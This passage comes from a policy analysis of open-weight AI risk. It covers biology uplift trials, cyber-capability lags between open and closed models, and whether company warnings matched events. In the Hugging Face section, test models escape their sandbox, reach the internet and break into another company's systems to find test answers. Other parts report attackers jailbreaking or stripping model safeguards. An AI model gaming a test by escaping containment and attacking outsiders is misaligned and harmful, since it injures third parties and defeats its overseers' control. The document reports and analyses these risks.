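Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

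The partial results favour AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62). The best guess is that AI helps modestly, but it may not help at all.

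The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This supports the distinction between knowledge and skill, because watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a correct description.

The trial was also less conclusive than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The work was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the trial provided an equipped laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It was harder in others, because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while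 a determined group could take longer.

Even with these limits, the result is a good reason to doubt that high test scores turn directly into laboratory success. A trial co-author wrote for METR that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

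### People with some training

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the study hardly tests this idea.

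Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their evidence is examples of the guidance that models give. Correct guidance is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than watching people try to follow it, and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong when they try.

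A government programme would already have laboratories and trained staff, so knowledge might be the main thing it lacked. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Trials with novices couldn't settle whether a model would help such programmes. METR's author wants researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts, but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

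### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how capable a skilled attacker could make the model after downloading its weights, and how that compared with what people could already use. Other developers had usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. OpenAI assumed the attacker understood machine learning and could spend at least $1 million on computing power, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

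The researchers first trained a copy to comply with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then gave it a web browser and trained it on biology problems to make it as capable as they could. They compared it with a version of the closed model o3 that didn't refuse, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Four tests covered planning, practical know-how and finding faults in laboratory procedures.

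The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the know-how test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but often by a small margin. It was about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on know-how, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding errors in procedures, and clearly ahead of the other open models only on a new troubleshooting test. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.

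OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was available. One reason was that the altered model was, on the whole, no better than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other was that, on most tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

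The comparison with other open models probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same harmful training, which might have improved them too. But OpenAI may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Its researchers admit that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. OpenAI had halved some of the biology data in pre-training, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. The researchers left open whether an attacker could gain more by training on the material that had been filtered out.

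The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance, because o3 had outscored 94% of virologists and OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Gpt-oss scored no higher than o3, but that doesn't show whether o3 itself could help a novice, and OpenAI's study did not have people try to use either model.

Still, OpenAI published results that others can use to criticise its decision. Its conclusion applies to gpt-oss and the alternatives available that summer. The researchers warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

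### A trial with Kimi K3

In 2026 Reflection AI ran a small trial before releasing Beam. Twenty participants without scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only the model they were given. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. A specialist scored the plans.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten K3 users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

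Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support this because it had no group with only the internet, so it didn't measure what either model added to internet access. The conclusion also gives too little weight to the person who scored 56, since one success is enough for a pandemic. With one such person in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That person wrote a partly successful plan and didn't make a virus, but the result is a reason to run a larger trial.

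The lower scores with Beam are slight evidence that it helps less than K3. But Beam refuses dangerous biology requests more often, so part of the difference may come from refusals that an attacker could remove. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" by comparing it with other open models, so the rating doesn't reflect any danger Beam shares with them.

Independent evidence on K3 would help, but the joint British and American government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), focused on hacking. A competitor's 20-person trial is therefore some of the most direct evidence on how K3 might help a novice with biology.

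Better trials are possible but slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. A METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between, but notes that this schedule doesn't suit irreversible releases, so the developer of an open model needs the evidence before release.

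## Cyberattacks: the months between closed and open models

Hacking requires no laboratory work or specialist supplies, so a capable model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself rather than just explain how. Researchers can test this fairly directly by giving a model a simulated company network and measuring how far it gets. So far, closed models have done best in these tests, and much of the dispute is about how soon open models will match them.

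### Measuring the lag

To measure an open model's lag, take its score on a test, find the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high, and count the days from then to the open model's release. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as:

gap = *D* − *T*

*D* is the day the open model came out, and *T* is the day the first closed model reached its score.

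In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, using an index of general ability that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323. Amazon published its weights on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached that level.

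Raschka also gives figures of 93 and 177 days, which count up to 3 December, the day he published them. K3.1 Pro's weights had been out for 29 days by then (64 + 29 = 93) and Ergo's for two (175 + 2 = 177). The figures at release measure how quickly Moonshot and Amazon caught up, while the later ones measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open models. The later figures increase daily until someone publishes a better open model.

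Neither figure measures how much better the closed models are. On 3 December the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic had released a model that day with a score of 450, the gap would have grown to 113 points, but K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind. The jump would affect the lag only later, if open developers took longer to match the new model.

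In Raschka's figures, the gap at release doesn't narrow steadily either. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

All these figures start from the day the public could use a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing one, K3.1 Pro was really about four months behind at release. Moonshot presumably also had K3.1 Pro for a while before publishing it, which matters for judging which company is ahead but not for measuring how long an ability exists before anyone can download it.

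### Why the estimates differ

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* in May 2026 that the general lag had averaged four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the hacking scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

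UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag shrank on its tests.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
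| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Attacking a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

Barry's estimate differs from Raschka's 64 days partly because it came out before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The two figures also measure different skills.

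The gap also depends on the length of the task. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, some suited to people with little security knowledge and others to experts with over ten years' experience. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, at every level of difficulty. But in the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network result as weaker evidence. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

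Open models also look much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In June 2026, two security firms found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI then tested GLM-5.2 on turning known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%.

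GLM-5.3's results also varied by test. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, which suggests a lag that the CyberGym score doesn't show. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

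Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark belongs to a period. Developers improve their models on it until most score near the top and it no longer separates them. An open model can therefore catch up on an old test while closed models pull ahead at something the test doesn't cover. The paper found that open models took half as long to match the first closed model in each new period as in the one before. But its authors think the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed developer makes an advance and narrowing as others work out how to copy it. A short lag late in one cycle is therefore a poor guide to the lag at the start of the next. UK AISI similarly warns that its estimate for earlier models can't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps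 in hacking ability it had seen.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason why hacking ability might lag. If Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve K3, as a White House official alleged, the answers it collected would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. Safeguards on closed models would then also slow down the open models that copy them. This is only a guess, since Moonshot might have trained K3 less on hacking.

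Testers often switch off the closed providers' filters to see everything a model can do, and this is the most important limitation when using the results to judge misuse. The results show when a closed model first had an ability, which may be earlier than when a criminal could use it. A criminal who can jailbreak the closed model has the ability as soon as that model does, but if the filters work, he may first get it from an open model six months later.

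### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American governments, through UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task is based on a real flaw, found since 2023, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model receives the flawed software and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It gets partial credit for each stage it reaches, so a score of 32% doesn't mean it fully solved 32% of the tasks.

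The final stage is full code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the leading American models reached it in an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the simulated network, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

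Partial progress could still help a skilled attacker finish an attack that K3 had started, but someone who relied on the model to do everything would have failed to exploit any of these 41 flaws.

The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attacker started with a way in and had to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four public closed models had already completed the attack at least once, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

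One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 65%. Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that one run through this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

But the simulation made repeated attempts easier than they would be in practice. The network had no defenders or defensive software, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. In a real company, a failed first attempt might alert someone who would block the next nine. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. This is a narrower danger than being able to break into a bank, but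 many small businesses and local clinics are probably this vulnerable.

The testers also call the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The testers had turned off the external filters on the American companies' models but left K3 as it was, and its safeguards didn't stop it from building or carrying out attacks. The comparison therefore shows that K3 was much worse at hacking than the best closed models, but that ordinary users could use nearly all of the ability it had.

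### Time to prepare, or a countdown

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before an open model gives the same ability to everyone else. This is a reason for closed developers to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

Others see the same months as the time left to prepare for attacks that use open models. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. A newsletter in Lawfare took this to mean that governments no longer thought they could keep powerful hacking models away from malicious users. It argued that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos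 moot.

That conclusion was premature, because the July tests showed that the best open models were still far behind at exploitation. But in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Anthropic announced that model. They work for Anthropic, which gains if customers see Chinese open models as dangerous. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 that month and rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but that rating doesn't show that it equals Mythos Preview.

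The two readings rest on the same facts but differ on whether withholding a model is worthwhile. That depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software on the day of its release, the software's maker needs 30 days to fix it, and hospitals need another 90 to install the update. If an open model that can find the same flaw comes out 180 days later, the hospitals have 60 days to spare. If it comes out after 64 days, they are exposed for 56 days. Whether early access protects the hospitals could therefore depend on whether the lag is two months or six.

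Early access also has to lead to repairs. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's selected partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. This warning is useful, but a flaw is still dangerous until somebody has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Organisations outside the programme also get less time to search their own systems for flaws.

Open developers can give defenders more time by delaying the release of a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, and used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is a long delay for a company racing its competitors, but it is short for a hospital that has to prepare. The safeguards didn't make up for the lack of time, since Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64%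 to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques. None of those techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tried.

### Attack and defence in the same code

Software fixes can reach users within days, but publishing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes before it sends users the finished update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open model could write a working exploit in the days between.

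Researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have copied files and stolen saved passwords from a person who merely visited the attacker's web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, but the whole Firefox project, including setup, cost more than $100,000. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

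This greatly reduces the time and expertise that some attacks require. It is also stronger evidence of danger than a benchmark score, because the targets were current versions of a browser with about 200 million users. But similar attempts on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent roughly $100,000 on computing. The result also doesn't show that open models help attackers more than defenders overall, and Ament and colleagues say they make no such claim.

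The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October update, which should make later attacks harder. By Z.ai's count, the company and its partners had already used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. An attacker with the same model could have found many of these flaws.

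The advantage may therefore go to whichever side acts faster. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and shorten the wait before users get them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when a model can build an attack in under two days. Big browser makers can send updates to users automatically, but a factory running old control software can't benefit from a quick fix if stopping the machines to install it would cost too much.

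### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI gave the test to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

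The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages to the environment, and used it to reach a computer with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were fixated on solving the test.

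According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack through its AI-assisted monitoring, shut the intruder out, and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. The next day it connected this activity to the break-in, and it told the public on 21 July.

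The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that safeguards in two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, blocked much of this work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, which helped it reconstruct the attack and identify which credentials the intruder had reached.

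People who worry about open weights can point out that OpenAI had to remove safeguards from its models to run this test, whereas anyone can remove them from a downloaded model. OpenAI could also deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards. If an open model with the same abilities and the same fixation on its goals had caused the break-in, copies would have stayed in use. The incident is therefore both a failure by a closed developer and a warning about what future open models might do.

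Supporters of openness can answer that OpenAI, as a closed developer, was supposed to have the advantage of monitoring its models, yet it noticed nothing until six days after the compromise ended. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual deployment safeguards off for the test, so the delay is little evidence of how well it monitors paying customers. The incident does show that a model can harm outsiders before it is released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

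Brookings cites the refusals as an argument for open models. GLM-5.2 was enough for the investigators, even though it scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at building attacks. So the case supports having a capable open model ready more than it supports publishing the weights of the strongest hacking models. A defender facing a more skilled intruder might need a stronger model.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and sent its complaints to the providers. OpenAI has since added the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders more help with security work. The programme can spare other victims the same delay only if they join before they are attacked.

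## Whether the companies' warnings have matched events

A company exaggerates a danger when it claims more than its evidence supports. Outsiders often can't see that evidence, but they can later ask four questions about a warning. Has the predicted harm, or the ability to cause it, appeared? Do experts with no financial stake agree? Does the company treat its own products as equally dangerous? Has it given anything up because of its stated beliefs?

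A single answer about whether the warnings matched events is not enough. A predicted harm may not happen because people took precautions, and a company can sincerely believe a warning that turns out to be wrong. A year without the harm doesn't refute a forecast of a 30% risk, which implies a 70% chance that nothing will happen. The exact wording of a warning also matters, because critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than the company made.

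### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and released a much smaller version. It mainly feared that people would use the full model to produce convincing disinformation cheaply.

The digital-rights group EFF agreed that the subject deserved debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others defended the decision to withhold the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

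OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August it published one with 774 million parameters and said that malicious use of that version could change its plan to release the full model. It published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Its partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. But people in a survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to publish, an early example of judging a release by the risk it adds.

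The lack of recorded misuse doesn't show that the warning was wrong, because outsiders had only the smaller versions during those nine months and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. But withholding the model may not have achieved much, since other groups could build their own. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from that August, reported that OpenAI knew of five groups that had done so.

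OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 might be misused, but hadn't predicted a disaster, and it published the model when the misuse didn't appear. The publicity was harder to justify. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research. That is a good reason to practise on a fairly harmless model, but it suggests that OpenAI was thinking more about future models than about GPT-2.

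### Amodei's forecast to the Senate

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in using biology to cause harm required knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He wrote that the models of the time could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years models would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put suitable safeguards in place.

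The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a passage from his spoken statement that doesn't include the condition about safeguards. Without that condition, the forecast sounds much firmer.

Amodei based the forecast partly on how quickly AI was improving. By his figures, developers each year used two to five times as many chips to train a model as the year before, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Together, these give roughly a 6-fold to 20-fold increase a year. Over the forecast period, that comes to between about 30-fold in two years and 8,000-fold in three. These figures support the prediction that models would get much better, but they don't show which skills a model would gain or whether it would gain all the skills an attacker lacks.

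The more direct evidence came from six months of tests that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. Amodei described the results only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Publishing the details might have helped an attacker, so withholding them was reasonable, but outsiders could not check the claim. Amodei pointed out that the head of RAND, which did not sell AI models, had raised similar concerns that March. RAND's own experiment later found that AI made no measurable difference to attack planning. This result fits Amodei's description of the models of 2023 but is little evidence for or against his forecast for later ones.

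The forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. The safeguards that Bengio and colleagues describe, which companies added in 2025, were a response to uncertainty and do not prove that models helped novices. By then models were outscoring specialists on written tests, but the main laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices on its central tasks. Models had therefore supplied many of the missing pieces that can be written down, but nobody has shown that they supplied the practical ones. The forecast of "all the missing pieces" was too strong for beginners, though it was presented as a risk rather than a certainty. Nobody has run a comparable trial with trained teams.

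Amodei also claimed less about open models in his testimony than the later dispute might suggest. He listed three ways bad actors could get around careful companies: build a model, steal one, or adapt an open one "if powerful enough open-source models become available". This was a conditional warning about future models, not a claim that open AI is fundamentally unsafe.

He applied the warning to Anthropic's products too. The company had trained its models to be less likely to answer dangerous biology questions and built systems to detect people who kept asking. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release and accepted in his testimony that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", though saying so did not require Anthropic to slow down.

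### Claude Mythos and the charge of marketing

Anthropic's warning of April 2026 was easier to check because it concerned a model that already existed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) said that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser" if a user told it to. It built working attacks on one set of Firefox flaws 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

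Carlini and colleagues defended the restricted release by arguing that AI would eventually help defenders more than attackers, but that the period before then might be "tumultuous".

Anthropic also admitted that some of its claims were hard to verify. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published a short code, called a hash, for several of the unpublished reports. When a report comes out, anyone can recalculate its hash to confirm that the report existed in April and hasn't changed since. The hash doesn't show that the report is correct, so Anthropic also hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports. They gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

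The model did much worse on curl, a file-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model reported five "confirmed" security flaws. His team judged one to be a real flaw of low severity, three to be false alarms, and one to be an ordinary bug. He concludes that the hype was "primarily marketing" and that Mythos is at most slightly better than earlier AI tools.

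Flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, where other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year. Stenberg also cautions that curl is only one program. In Firefox, by contrast, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed that April.

Other critics tried to reproduce Anthropic's showcased results with cheaper models. One was Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which sells its own AI security system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight models, most of them open, the faulty pieces of code behind two of the flaws. All eight spotted the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, fully explained a subtler one in another operating system, OpenBSD.

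Giving a model the right few lines makes the task much easier, since most of the work is finding them among millions. Detecting a flaw is also less useful if the model flags safe code too. When Fort later gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, five of them flagged it as still unsafe in at least one of three runs.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which also sells security tools, reports a harder test. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, and described two of the models as open. Fort then built a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that has a cheap model write a briefing on a file, search the file for flaws and check its findings several times.

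| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort's first test | The faulty code, with some context | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models fully explained it |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No fully correct answer in 40 attempts | No fully correct answer in 40 attempts |
| Semgrep | Only the faulty function | The 3 closed models recognised the kind of flaw every time | Two models were each fully right once in 8 attempts |
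| Fort's scanner | The whole file, with a briefing | All 6 models found it at least once in 3 runs | No result reported |

In Fort's scanner, gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in all three. Semgrep's poor results therefore came partly from its simple instructions. Fort also used a small closed model to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, and got hundreds of possible bugs. Fort's team checked the best 30 to 40, with help from other AI tools, and some were real. The computing for both of Fort's kernel scans and the comparisons cost under $100 in total.

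These results weaken Anthropic's case that Mythos is unique in its ability to find flaws, but they don't test the claim about building attacks. Fort's models described how an attack might work, but nobody ran one, and Fort acknowledges that the most inventive step in Anthropic's FreeBSD attack was beyond them. Vidoc Security argued that public models already had the abilities Anthropic described. But according to The Decoder, Vidoc's successes on the OpenBSD flaw came from Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

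UK AISI, a British government body with no product to sell, had early access to Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would go to a given model about 10% of the time, so the successes alone are weak evidence that Mythos is better. But UK AISI also found that a later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

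OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos on the same tests, completing the company-network attack in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos had in April. Anthropic was therefore right that hacking ability had jumped, but the result weakens any suggestion that keeping one model private would contain the danger for long.

Independent experts disagreed about how alarming this was. Yoshua Bengio said that Mythos's abilities required urgent international cooperation, according to Fortune. Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama" and said smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In June the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies were also alarmed. They thought such models were only months away and called for a whole-of-society response, Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*.

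LeCun's argument is less comforting than the word "drama" suggests. If cheap models can do what Mythos does, releasing Mythos would add little risk, but only because the risk is already high. Stenberg, who thinks Anthropic oversold Mythos, accepts this point. He writes that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws and that anyone with time can now use them to do it.

### What people have misused AI for

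Warnings about biology and hacking concern harms that may still be ahead, but other harms are already common. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who didn't consent is well documented, though there is little systematic data on how often it happens or how severe it is.

Many AI-generated sexual images have been made with open image models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month on a single hidden forum and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. It warned that offenders could download the software and make such images offline, undetected. Closed services can also fail badly. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children.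 xAI had itself offered the feature, and was able to restrict it after an outcry.

This was the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk, and it needed no breakthrough in capability. Companies' most prominent warnings have been about biological weapons and hacking. Judging the warnings only by whether those catastrophes have happened would miss the clearest harm from open models so far.

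Fewer recorded cases of hacking and influence campaigns involve open models than closed ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to write and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. OpenAI has published similar accounts of influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues found that people use AI for manipulation but not yet widely, although experiments suggest that AI's arguments can be as persuasive as human ones.

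These cases came to light because closed providers can search their own records. Bengio and colleagues' evidence that states and criminals use AI in cyberattacks comes largely from AI companies' own analyses. Downloaded models leave no such records, so what becomes public depends on two numbers:

recorded cases = actual cases × share that somebody traces

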